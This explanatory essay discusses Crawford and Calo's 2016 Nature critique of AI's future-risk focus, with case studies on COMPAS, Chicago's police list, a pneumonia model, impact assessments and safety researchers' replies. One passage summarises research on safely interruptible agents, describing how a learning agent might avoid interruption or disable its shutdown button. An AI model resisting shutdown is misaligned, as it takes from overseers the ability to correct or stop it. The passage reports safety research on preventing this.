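# Crawford and Calo's 2016 critique of AI research's focus on future risk

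## What Crawford and Calo argued in 2016

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo (2016) published *There is a blind spot in AI research*, a three-page article about the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI), in *Nature* on 13 October 2016. They argued that hospitals, courts and police forces were already using AI on people, and that there was no agreed method for assessing its effects on those people over time. They also argued that fears about future AI were drawing researchers away from this problem. To address it, they proposed a broad kind of study they called social-systems analysis.

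Crawford was then a principal researcher at Microsoft Research in New York and a senior researcher at New York University's Information Law Institute. Calo was an assistant professor of law at the University of Washington and co-director of its Tech Policy Lab.

### The debate they joined

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans across most fields. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves beyond human understanding or control. People who fear either one often speak of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

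The idea goes back at least to 1965, when I. J. Good wrote of machines that would improve themselves in an "intelligence explosion". Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, describes how early hopes of human-level machines failed, and how most AI researchers turned to narrow, practical systems and avoided grander talk, partly for fear of losing respectability. That talk revived when deep learning, a way of training many-layered networks on data, started to produce striking results, and when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a sober book on how a superintelligent machine might come about and escape control. Celebrities, including the technology entrepreneur Elon Musk, also issued warnings.

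Andrew Ng compared worrying about future AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, suggested that AI more than 25 years away did not deserve attention. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that it could deserve attention. Baum calls the two camps "presentists" and "futurists", but acknowledges that some experts belong to both.

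The more common labels, near-term and long-term, are poor because they confuse when a system exists with when it affects people. A police database in use today, for example, can still affect people's lives thirty years from now. In the later history, AI safety refers to research on keeping AI systems, especially advanced ones, from causing serious unintended harm. AI ethics refers to research and advocacy centred on harms such as discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions.

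Crawford had already criticized the focus on future risk before the *Nature* article, in a *New York Times* op-ed published on 26 June 2016, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She wrote that warnings from Musk and Bostrom had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences", and that this "hand-wringing" was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". In her closing lines, which Boing Boing reprinted, she argued that the loudest of those worrying were affluent white men, for whom a machine predator was perhaps the biggest threat, but "for those who already face marginalization or bias, the threats are here". The *Nature* article does not repeat this argument about whose fears set the agenda.

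A series of public workshops that the White House ran with universities in 2016 prompted the article. *UW to host first of four White House public workshops* (University of Washington, 2016) lists workshops on law and policy in Seattle on 24 May, social good in Washington, D.C., on 7 June, safety and control in Pittsburgh on 28 June, and social and economic effects in New York on 7 July. Crawford and Calo helped to organise them. Both spoke in Seattle, and Crawford chaired the New York event with Meredith Whittaker of Google. Crawford called inequality, health, labour and ethics "the structural issues of the present" at the New York event, according to NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016).

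Many speakers at the first two of these meetings wanted short-term concerns put ahead of long-term ones, according to *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, Conn's (2016) account for the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology. Etzioni opened the Seattle session by saying that there was ample time to deal with human-level AI later. It is odd to come away from such a series complaining that fear of the future was crowding out the present, although speakers at a policy workshop are not a sample of the whole field. In the government's own report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published the day before the article, the National Science and Technology Council judged that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy.

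### From the blind spot to the three responses

Crawford and Calo begin with AI systems already in use. Physicians were using them to guide diagnoses, law firms to estimate a client's chance of winning, banks to decide on loans and employers to choose whom to hire. Yet, they write, there was no agreed way to assess the "sustained effects" of these systems on the people exposed to them, and this is the blind spot in the paper's title. The word "sustained" matters because a system's error rate at release does not show how five years of use affect a neighbourhood or a hospital ward.

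Crawford and Calo accept that AI may help to detect and reduce human prejudice, and they do not claim that it decides worse than people do. They object that where AI does harm, the harm falls more heavily on groups already at a disadvantage. They cite a 2013 study in which Google searches for first names common among black people were 25% more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal-record checks than searches for "white-identifying" names. They also cite a news investigation of the risk scores that American judges use.

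The article then takes up three ways in which people were already responding to such worries.

The first approach is compliance, or "deploy and comply". A company releases its system, follows the law and industry customs, and fixes what goes wrong. Google adjusted its image-recognition software in 2015 after it labelled a black couple as gorillas. Facebook made an exception to its ban on images of naked children after the public objected when it removed a famous Vietnam War photograph. Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and others had just formed the Partnership on AI to work on shared standards. Crawford and Calo accept that this approach brings quick improvements. But companies fix a fault only after somebody has suffered from it and complained, and they remain more or less free to test their products on the public.

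In "values in design", designers identify the people a product will affect, ask them what they care about through focus groups and similar methods, and build the answers into the product. Crawford and Calo want AI developers to do more of this, but they argue that the method usually assumes the system will be built. It therefore gives little help to a hospital deciding whether it should have the system at all, or whether a prototype is still too unreliable for patients.

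The third response is the thought experiment. Crawford and Calo write that hypothetical situations "have dominated the public debate around the social impacts of AI", and that the most discussed is a superintelligent machine that ends up ruling or destroying humanity. They spend more sentences, though, on the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle from 1967 in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Commentators had applied it to self-driving cars, which Crawford and Calo consider too narrow. Focusing on whom the car should hit leaves out whether the money for self-driving cars would do more good in public transport, how safe a car must be before it goes on the road, and how driverless traffic will affect congestion and jobs.

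### Social-systems analysis

The fourth approach, social-systems analysis, is Crawford and Calo's own. It covers every effect an AI system might have on anyone, at every stage from conception and design to deployment and regulation. It is therefore broader than an algorithmic impact assessment, which is a structured review of a system's likely effects on people, made before or during its use.

Crawford and Calo want researchers to start by studying how unequal access to information, wealth and basic services shapes the data from which AI systems learn. They discuss an algorithm used in Chicago to predict who would be involved in a shooting, and a hospital model that misjudged asthma patients. These examples raise the question of where the records came from and what the people in them would say about them. Another question is whether the risks and rewards fall evenly. If they did, a police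 force using prediction on residents would also use it to find officers prone to misconduct. Crawford and Calo also ask who is entitled to an explanation, since rich investors can have a financial decision explained to them, while a poor loan applicant often never learns why the loan was refused.

Crawford and Calo argued that the work would need philosophy, law, sociology, anthropology and science-and-technology studies (the study of how society and technology shape each other) alongside computer science. Their article ends by calling on governments, foundations and corporations to invest "much more" in it.

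The article's first example, AiCure, a phone app that watches patients take their pills, shows how such a study would differ from an ordinary trial. *Use of a Novel Artificial Intelligence Platform on Mobile Devices*, by Bain and colleagues, explains that the software uses the camera to recognise the patient's face and the drug, confirms that the patient has taken the dose, and sends a time-stamped record to an online dashboard, where suspicious activity triggers an alert. The review *Artificial intelligence-based tools for patient support to enhance medication adherence* describes a later version, in which a red alert meant strong evidence of a missed dose and an orange one meant suspicious behaviour. Human reviewers then checked the video, and staff could text or phone the patient. The protocol for *Youth Ending the HIV Epidemic (YEHE)* combined the app with payments to young adults with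 HIV.

Researchers have mostly measured whether people take their medicine. The review *Digital interventions in medication adherence* reports that Bain and colleagues found adherence 17.9% higher among schizophrenia patients using the app than among patients under a modified form of direct observation by staff. Crawford and Calo instead ask how the app changes the relationship between doctor and patient. A small trial of a similar app for stroke patients touched on this question. *Artificial Intelligence Solutions to Increase Medication Adherence in Patients With Non-communicable Diseases* reports that 83.3% of patients rated the app "extremely good" as a way to manage medication and improve the doctor-patient relationship. But the trial had 28 patients and lasted 12 weeks, and a satisfaction rating cannot show whether doctors with a dashboard stop asking patients how they are getting on,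 or stop believing what patients tell them.

Crawford and Calo give AiCure only one sentence, but their general questions apply to it and can't be answered with adherence figures. Can a patient see a red alert and dispute it? Does refusing the camera count against someone? If the patients being monitored have schizophrenia or HIV, would wealthier patients with other illnesses accept the same monitoring? Would a cheaper drug, or one with fewer doses, have made the app unnecessary?

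### Three claims, unequally supported

Crawford and Calo made three independent claims. First, they argued that deployed AI systems do harm and that there are no agreed methods for assessing it. Second, they argued that attention to future or existential risk from AI reduces attention or resources for present harms. Third, they proposed social-systems analysis as the remedy.

Most of the evidence Crawford and Calo give supports their diagnosis. They cite no survey of assessment methods, so their claim that no method is agreed on rests on their own knowledge and what they heard at the workshops. Their examples lend the claim some support. A researcher comparing search advertisements found one of the harms and journalists found another, using different methods, which is roughly what one would expect in a field without a common method.

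Crawford and Calo spend about a third of the text on their remedy, which they describe almost entirely in terms of what an analysis "could" investigate or "would" consider. They do not point to a finished example, say who should carry one out, or explain when a study of all possible effects on all parties is complete.

Crawford and Calo offer very little support for the claim that fears about future AI "are distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems". The claim appears in the line under the headline. An editor may have worded that line, since it refers to Crawford and Calo in the third person, but it matches what Crawford had written in June. The word "distracting" does not appear again. Four sentences in the body mention machine takeover or the singularity, and the claim rests mainly on the one about hypothetical situations dominating public debate. Crawford and Calo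 give no count of news stories, grants or researchers to back it up. Even if it is true, public debate could focus on killer robots without distracting the researchers who study loan algorithms.

In one of the four sentences, Crawford and Calo write that many researchers who reject the singularity still support putting "relatively untested AI systems into social institutions". Fear of superintelligence cannot explain why those researchers overlook the risks of such systems. Enthusiasm for the technology, which Crawford and Calo blame in the next sentence, would explain it better.

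Crawford and Calo's claim is more convincing as one about framing. In the trolley case, a vivid hypothetical shapes the discussion, and people stop asking duller questions about the same car. This can happen even if the money and time available aren't fixed. The framing claim is also more modest than the one under the headline, and Crawford and Calo illustrate it with cars, not superintelligence.

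Crawford and Calo write that all three existing responses "are valuable", including the one that covers thought experiments about superintelligence. They do not argue that superintelligence is impossible, or ask anyone to stop studying it.

Crawford and Calo's view of technical safety research is less clear. They mention in their discussion of compliance, alongside the mislabelled photographs, that Google had proposed a "red button" for systems that seem to be getting out of control. This refers to Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents*. Laurent Orseau worked at Google DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. MIRI announced the paper in *New paper* (2016) as work on "error-tolerant agent designs".

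Orseau and Armstrong's paper concerns agents that learn by trial and error to collect rewards, and has little to do with compliance. They imagine a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. The robot may learn to stay indoors because it treats the interruptions as part of the job. A more capable agent might learn to disable its shutdown button. Orseau and Armstrong define what it means for an agent to learn as though nobody will interrupt it again. They prove that one standard learning method, Q-learning, already meets this definition under certain conditions, while another, Sarsa, needs a small change. They then take up the fear, citing Bostrom's book, that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down, and prove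 that even an idealised agent too powerful for any real computer to run can be made safely interruptible.

The article therefore uses a paper that deals directly with the fear of superintelligence as an example of a company keeping out of trouble. Such research is neither compliance nor a thought experiment like the trolley problem, and it doesn't fit under any of the three headings, so readers cannot tell whether Crawford and Calo would count it as part of the distraction.

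## How the article's examples and proposed method fared

Crawford and Calo took their examples of harm from other people's research. Three of the examples are specific enough to compare with the original studies: the scores that American courts use to predict reoffending, a Chicago police programme that tried to predict shootings, and a hospital model for pneumonia patients.

### Reoffending scores

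According to the article, the algorithms "widely used by judges" to predict reoffending are almost twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as white ones. The figure comes from the news organisation ProPublica, which tested one product, Northpointe's COMPAS, in one place, Broward County, Florida. The county used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's journalists matched scores from 2013 and 2014 to criminal records. They counted defendants who scored 5 or more as flagged, and those arrested again within two years as having reoffended. Among black defendants who did not reoffend, 45% were flagged, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Among white defendants who reoffended, 48% were not flagged, compared with 28% of black defendants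 who reoffended.

Northpointe instead asked whether flagged black and white defendants reoffended at similar rates. By ProPublica's own figures they roughly did, at 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy the customers, mainly judges, but that things "look very different" to defendants, especially those wrongly marked as future criminals.

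Both sides had calculated correctly. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a tool generally can't pass both tests when one group reoffends more often than the other.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, with 50 reoffenders in the first and 40 in the second. In each group, the tool flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group, it flags 30 reoffenders. Those 30 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly. Those 20 are 40% of the people in the group who do not reoffend. In the second group, it flags 24 reoffenders and 40 people in total, so it wrongly flags 16 of the 60 people who do not reoffend, or 27%.

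Chouldechova's general formula for the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged (FPR, the false positive rate) is:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups reoffend at different rates (p), but the share of flagged people who reoffend (PPV) and the share of reoffenders the tool misses (FNR) are the same in both, then the share of non-reoffenders it flags (FPR) has to differ, unless the flags are never wrong. In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

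The tool could wrongly flag 27% of the first group's non-reoffenders instead of 40%, but either the reliability of its flags or the number of reoffenders it caught would have to change. If it wrongly flagged only 13 people in that group and still caught 30 reoffenders, its flags would be right about 70% of the time there, compared with 60% in the second group. If flags stayed 60% reliable in both groups, the tool could catch only 20 of the first group's 50 reoffenders.

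Chouldechova also shows that when a flag adds a fixed penalty, the difference between the groups' average penalties is that penalty multiplied by the gap in flag rates. If a flag meant six more months in jail, people who would not have reoffended would serve an extra 2.4 months on average in the first group and 1.6 months in the second. If a flag led to drug treatment, the gap could benefit the first group. Whether the system does harm therefore depends on both the scores and how courts use them, and ProPublica did not measure how courts used them.

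The proof takes p as given, and p here is a rate of arrest. If police arrest black residents more readily for the same conduct, the 51% partly measures police behavior. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to ask where data like these come from, and neither ProPublica's test nor Northpointe's can answer that question.

ProPublica's data also had a simpler flaw. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a processing error raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error changes the 63% and 59% figures but has little effect on the 45% and 23% that made the story famous.

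The article's number therefore holds up, but only for one product in one county. The article gives only ProPublica's side of the dispute, although Northpointe had already replied. Chouldechova posted the first version of the proof in October 2016, the month the article came out, so it was too new to cite. The dispute is probably the best evidence for the claim that nobody had agreed on how to assess these systems, because two parties looked at the same defendants and reached opposite conclusions. But it also complicates that claim. More research would not have produced a test that satisfied everybody, because somebody has to decide which mistake is worse.

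### The Chicago police list

The article says a study found that Chicago's "heat maps" led police to target certain people without reducing crime. The study, *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), evaluated the Strategic Subjects List, which was a list of 426 named people and not a map. The wording may come from the list's nickname, which appears in mathbabe's *Chicago's "Heat List" predicts arrests, doesn't protect people or deter crime* (2016). The difference matters because a reader who saw "heat maps" could take the study as evidence against programmes aimed at places, which Saunders and colleagues point out have given police their best results.

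The first version of the model predicted who would be killed. It simply counted how often police had arrested a person together with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of such a victim, over the previous five years. In March 2013 headquarters sent the names to district commanders and left them to decide what to do.

Chicago refused to assign people to the list at random, so Saunders and colleagues built a comparison group from 17,754 people who had some arrest link to a homicide victim but were not on the list. They gave more weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, arrest record and risk score. Over the following year, people on the list were no less likely than the comparison group to be shot or killed. They were about 50% more likely to have at least one recorded contact with police, and nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting,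 though that last result is based on only nine people from the list and five from the comparison group. Police told the researchers that officers looked at the list for suspects when a shooting happened.

Homicides in Chicago did fall after the list was introduced. But when the researchers tested earlier months as the start date, they found a similar fall each time, so the decline had begun before the list. Only three of the 405 people killed in the city that year were on it.

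The article is right that the list drew police attention and did not reduce violence. It is less clear that poor prediction was the reason violence did not fall. Saunders and colleagues interviewed commanders in all 22 districts and sat in on management meetings, where more than two-thirds of the presentations did not mention the list. They came to doubt whether the pilot counted as a prevention strategy. A better model would not have helped much if officers had nothing to offer the people on the list beyond a visit.

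Later events support Crawford and Calo more strongly than the study they cited. By the time the evaluation of version 1 came out, police were using version 5. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that nobody had evaluated versions 2 to 5, although the city had received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the models. The later models left out gunshot victims who had never been arrested, but scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, even for minor, non-violent offences. As more people qualified, the list grew to 399,412 by July 2018.

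The scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019. Arrests counted toward a score whether or not a conviction followed. People visited by police because of their score could face harsher charges at their next arrest. One commander guessed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but police records identified 16.3% as members. Senior staff told the inspectors that no outside agency could see the scores, but the county sheriff had had access since 2015. By then the scores also appeared in a mapping application, which Saunders and colleagues had not studied.

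Police shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, after seven years. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, pointed to years of public criticism and said police should never have used the scores. Criticism may have helped end the programme, but money probably mattered too. The federal grant had run out a month earlier, and police had no plan to pay for the models without it. They also had no copy of the algorithm, which the university team that built it still held.

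### The pneumonia model

The article's medical example is the least accurate of the three. Crawford and Calo write that a machine-learning technique for predicting pneumonia complications "instructed doctors to send patients with asthma home". The study they cite, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), does not report that any model instructed doctors to do this.

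The pneumonia example comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Researchers trained several kinds of model on patient records. One kind produced readable rules, including one that said asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually put pneumonia patients with asthma straight into intensive care, and the care was so good that they died at a lower rate than other patients. Using this pattern to decide whom to admit would have denied those patients the care that kept them alive.

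The researchers noticed the rule before any trial. They reasoned that their most accurate models, neural networks, must have learned it too. They could have corrected for asthma, but they couldn't read a neural network to find out what else it had learned, so they judged the networks too risky for real patients. They used logistic regression instead, a simpler method that gives each factor a visible weight. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could correct that by changing one number.

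The article also gets the cause slightly wrong when it says that patients with asthma rarely appeared in the records of people who needed further care. According to Caruana and colleagues, the model learned from data on which patients died, and that data included patients with asthma who survived.

Engineers therefore stopped this system before it could hurt anyone, without an outside body telling them to. That doesn't show that the danger was imaginary, since they found the asthma rule only because somebody happened to be testing a readable method on the same data. When Caruana and colleagues went back to the records of 14,199 patients with a newer readable model, which draws a separate risk graph for each factor, they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect people, probably for the same reason. Nobody had noticed this in the 1990s, but in a 2017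 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said that the old neural network had probably learned about chest pain too.

The new model also produced a strange graph for heart rate, which led the team to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently treated any rate in that range as normal and entered a zero. To correct such problems, a researcher has to know how a ward treats its patients and fills in its forms. This supports Crawford and Calo's call to study the hospital practices behind the data, even though the harm they describe did not happen.

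### From social-systems analysis to impact assessments

Social-systems analysis, the broad study that Crawford and Calo proposed, did not become a standard method under that name. The closest thing to it in government is the algorithmic impact assessment. Crawford and three colleagues proposed an early version for public agencies in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz et al., 2018), published by the AI Now Institute.

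Their model was the environmental impact statement, which American federal agencies must write before taking an action that could affect the environment. An agency considering an automated decision system would first announce the system's purpose and whom it would affect. It would assess the likely effects on fairness, justice and bias, and plan how outside researchers could examine the system once it was running. The public could then comment, and could challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use. All of this would happen before the agency committed to using the system, however it acquired it. According to the report, the data company Palantir gave its software to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council. When the arrangement became public, the mayor's office declined to renew it.

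This addresses one of the article's main complaints, that existing methods assumed somebody would build the system. Reisman and colleagues want communities to be able to decide "where – or if" a system is acceptable. But the assessment cannot block a system. It gives residents and elected officials information and time to object, while the agency and its overseers still make the decision. It is also narrower than what Crawford and Calo had asked for, because it covers only public agencies and would exclude a bank's loan model or AiCure in a private clinic.

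Reisman and colleagues have modest expectations. They write that environmental statements have "by no means solved" environmental damage, though observers credit the statements with making federal agencies take the environment more seriously.

Canada made a version of algorithmic impact assessment compulsory for its federal government, under a directive that took effect in April 2019. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels. The requirement covers systems that make or support decisions about people's rights or interests. Examples in the Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* include deciding who may enter the country and opening an investigation into someone's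 conduct.

The department that wants the system fills in the form. Draft amendments from November 2024 give the job to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme or another senior official. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the department must publish the result before the system goes into production, and must update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions change. Systems that score at level 2 or above also need a peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. At level 3, the department's own deputy head must approve the system before it runs. At level 4, the approval must come from outside the department, from a committee of ministers called the Treasury Board.

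Of the article's three cases, such a form would have helped most in Chicago. Each new version of the list would have needed another review, and police would have had to publish something about a system that their own commanders misunderstood. It would have helped less with the pneumonia model, since an official can answer every question about data quality without discovering that patients with asthma go straight to intensive care. A question about bias in a reoffending score would not settle whether to apply ProPublica's test or Northpointe's. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021) calls the Canadian version "checklist-style", which seems fair.

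There is good evidence that departments use the form. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, lists agencies that have completed it, including the federal police, and describes how the officials in charge keep revising the questions and scoring. But a completed form does not show that a department changed its plans. To find that out, somebody would have to compare what departments intended before the assessment with what they later used, and count the systems they dropped.

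The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a third version. Article 27 requires a fundamental-rights impact assessment before an organisation first uses certain high-risk systems. The requirement applies to public bodies, to private organisations that provide public services, and to companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, so it covers the lenders that the AI Now proposal left out. The organisation has to describe how it will use the system, which groups of people the system may affect, what harm they could suffer, who will supervise the system, and how the organisation will respond if harm occurs.

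The organisation carries out this assessment itself and sends the result to a national regulator. It does not have to wait for the regulator's consent or invite public comment. Other parts of the Act can stop a system in ways that Article 27 cannot. They allow regulators to order a dangerous system out of use, and they ban some practices outright, including predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person. Because of the word "solely", a police force could still use a score that it combines with other information.

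The assessment was still not compulsory in December 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported that July. The earlier date applies to uses such as policing and credit, and therefore to Article 27. Until then nobody can measure whether the European duty changes what organisations buy or how they use it.

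All three versions put the assessment before use, and Canada's also requires updates, so they partly do what Crawford and Calo wanted. They are weakest on the "sustained effects" the article began with. The Chicago evaluation comes closest to social-systems analysis of any work in these cases. Outside researchers spent months interviewing commanders and followed the people on the list for a year. The study needed a federal grant and access to police records, and by the time it came out the list was four versions newer. Neither Canada's questionnaire nor Article 27 requires anyone to pay for a study like that. Reisman and colleagues did want outside researchers to track effects over time, but they list funding among the challenges.

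## How safety researchers replied and how critics restated the charge

AI safety researchers have mostly answered the distraction claim in general rather than the *Nature* article. Baum (2016) published an early reply to Crawford's op-ed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 6 October, a week before the article came out. That November, Dafoe and Russell replied to Oren Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) cite the article in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, but only in passing, as an example of the near-term side calling long-term concerns overblown and a distraction.

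Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Bostrom had never claimed superintelligence was close, and that by Etzioni's reasoning about distant dates, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. This is a good answer to Etzioni, but Crawford and Calo's complaint was about how worrying about future risk affects other work, not about dates. That complaint could be right even if the worry is reasonable.

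### Money, talent and headlines

Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, took the complaint more literally and asked what immediate and longer-term safety work could be competing for. Much of the money for research on advanced AI came from donors such as Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Krakovna argued that these donors cared about advanced AI in particular and were unlikely to fund safety work unrelated to it, so their grants did not take money away from other work. The two fields had "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". Krakovna also saw little competition for talent, because few researchers had moved into advanced AI safety and the two fields attracted different people. Somebody who cares mainly about social justice, for example, is more likely to study algorithmic bias than superintelligence.

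Krakovna conceded the point about media attention. Krakovna considered most articles about advanced AI alarmist and their overall effect "highly negative", and would have been very happy for the media to drop superintelligence altogether and write about the safety and ethics of existing systems. Etzioni and his two critics also agreed that the media had misrepresented the risk. These safety researchers therefore offered little resistance to Crawford and Calo's remark that hypothetical situations had dominated public debate. But Krakovna disliked the coverage for a different reason, which was that it had led some AI researchers to dismiss the risk on the basis of a caricature.

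The funding argument is plausible for private donors with fixed interests. It is weaker for a parliament with limited legislative time, or a company deciding how many people to put on its ethics team, because donors' preferences do not settle those decisions. Krakovna also gave no figures, and the claim that the "brain drain" was negligible described a very small field in 2018 and could stop being true if the field grew.

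### Problems in common

Baum replied in 2016 that people need not choose between present and future problems, because some work helps with both. AI researchers could come to see the point of their job as benefiting society rather than building clever technology for its own sake. Governments could hire people who understand AI, though this was difficult because companies paid much more. Engineers could work on preventing the harmful side effects that can occur when a machine pursues the goal it was given. For example, a drone programmed to kill terrorists should not also kill civilians, and a superintelligence built to trade shares should not attack people.

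In the 2018 paper, Baum proposed dividing people into "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who pursue it for its own sake. Baum rewrote a paragraph of Crawford's op-ed, replacing fear of superintelligence with "intellectual triumphalism" as the distraction. The rewritten version fits the *Nature* article fairly well, since Crawford and Calo blamed the use of untested systems in social institutions on enthusiasm for the technology. Baum also advised societalists to emphasise near-term problems, because AI researchers and officials already cared about those, and to expect the habit of caring to last until more advanced systems arrived.

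Brauner and Chan made a similar case in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time* in August 2023. They had helped draft a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety that May, that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They traced present and future harms to the same causes. One is that nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend. Their example is an algorithm meant to direct health care to the patients who needed it most. It used past spending as a measure of need, and because hospitals had spent less on black patients, it discriminated against them. Another cause is competition, which rewards companies for releasing systems before checking them properly.

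The overlap covers only part of Crawford and Calo's concerns. The health algorithm had effects its designers did not intend, but much of the trouble with Chicago's police list came from what officers did with the names. Better methods for making AI follow its designers' intentions would not have helped the people on the list, and they would not settle which kind of mistake a reoffending score should avoid.

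Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. They argued that people worried about the long term should care about today's research directions, policies and collaborations, because these could shape what happens later. They also argued that people worried about the short term could use the first group's forecasting and contingency planning. The benefits look uneven, because forecasts might help a regulator prepare for the next generation of systems but offer little to someone whose loan application a bank has just rejected.

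Another version of the argument treats present harms as contributors to existential risk. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) borrowed the idea of a risk factor, meaning something that may not destroy humanity itself but makes a catastrophe more likely or weakens the response to one. The usual example is a war between great powers. They suggested that AI could be a risk factor without reaching human-level intelligence, because existing systems could shift power between states, companies and citizens, and damage the information people rely on. A race between the United States and China, for instance, could discourage safety precautions and make it harder for governments to cooperate on other dangers.

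Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present this as a hypothesis and map possible causal routes, without estimating how much risk each adds. Their argument gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about surveillance and predictive policing. But it also has a drawback for the people already affected by those systems. If their treatment matters because it may contribute to a catastrophe, an injustice that contributes nothing is no longer a concern, however bad it is.

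### What the labels mix up

Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that much of the quarrel came from the words "near-term" and "long-term". They found four separate questions inside them:

- whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones
- whether to study immediate effects on society or effects far in the future
- whether to prefer well-understood problems or accept speculative ones
- whether to look at harms of every size or concentrate on the most extreme

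Each is a matter of degree, and a person's answer to one does not determine their answers to the others. Writers often switched between them without noticing. One guide to AI policy, for example, defined near-term issues by timing, as those society was already grappling with, and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly with much more advanced AI.

If researchers take "long-term" to mean "about superintelligence", they may neglect the lasting effects of ordinary systems. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and how applications that rely on large amounts of data are affecting expectations of privacy. Crawford and Calo's "sustained effects" belong in this category, since they come from current systems but are at least partly long-term.

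The disagreement remains even after the labels are sorted out, since two researchers could apply all four questions perfectly and still disagree about which project to fund. Prunkl and Whittlestone do not claim otherwise. They accept that working on the most certain problems and working on the most extreme ones are "somewhat in tension", and that this may be a central cause of the divide.

### The cost of dismissing a grave risk

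In June 2023 *Nature* returned to the subject with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023) replied the next month in *Nature and the Machines*. Both had led centres in Cambridge that study such risks, and Connelly still directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once, but they objected more strongly to the editors' phrase "fearmongering narratives".

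Price and Connelly start from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency departments therefore test many healthy people with mild chest pain, because an unnecessary test is a small burden compared with a death from a missed heart attack. Price and Connelly compare AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that its rubber seals might fail in the cold, managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price and Connelly suggest that the acceptable risk for a technology that might threaten eight billion people should be no higher than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which they put at about 1 in 10 million.

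They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. The engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas leading AI scientists disagree about a system that nobody has built. The aviation figure is also hard to apply, because it comes from counting accidents over millions of flights, and no such count exists for human extinction. Still, the argument does not depend on an exact number, because *Nature*'s editors had no way of knowing that the risk was low enough to dismiss.

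The argument from high stakes is a weaker answer to the 2016 article, which did not dismiss the risk. Price and Connelly show that somebody should look into the danger, but not how much attention it should get. Their hospital example also assumes that a false alarm does little harm. If worrying about superintelligence takes time and money away from people whom AI is harming now, a false alarm hurts those people. The argument therefore depends on whether Krakovna is right that the two kinds of work barely compete.

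### Who sets the agenda, and who profits

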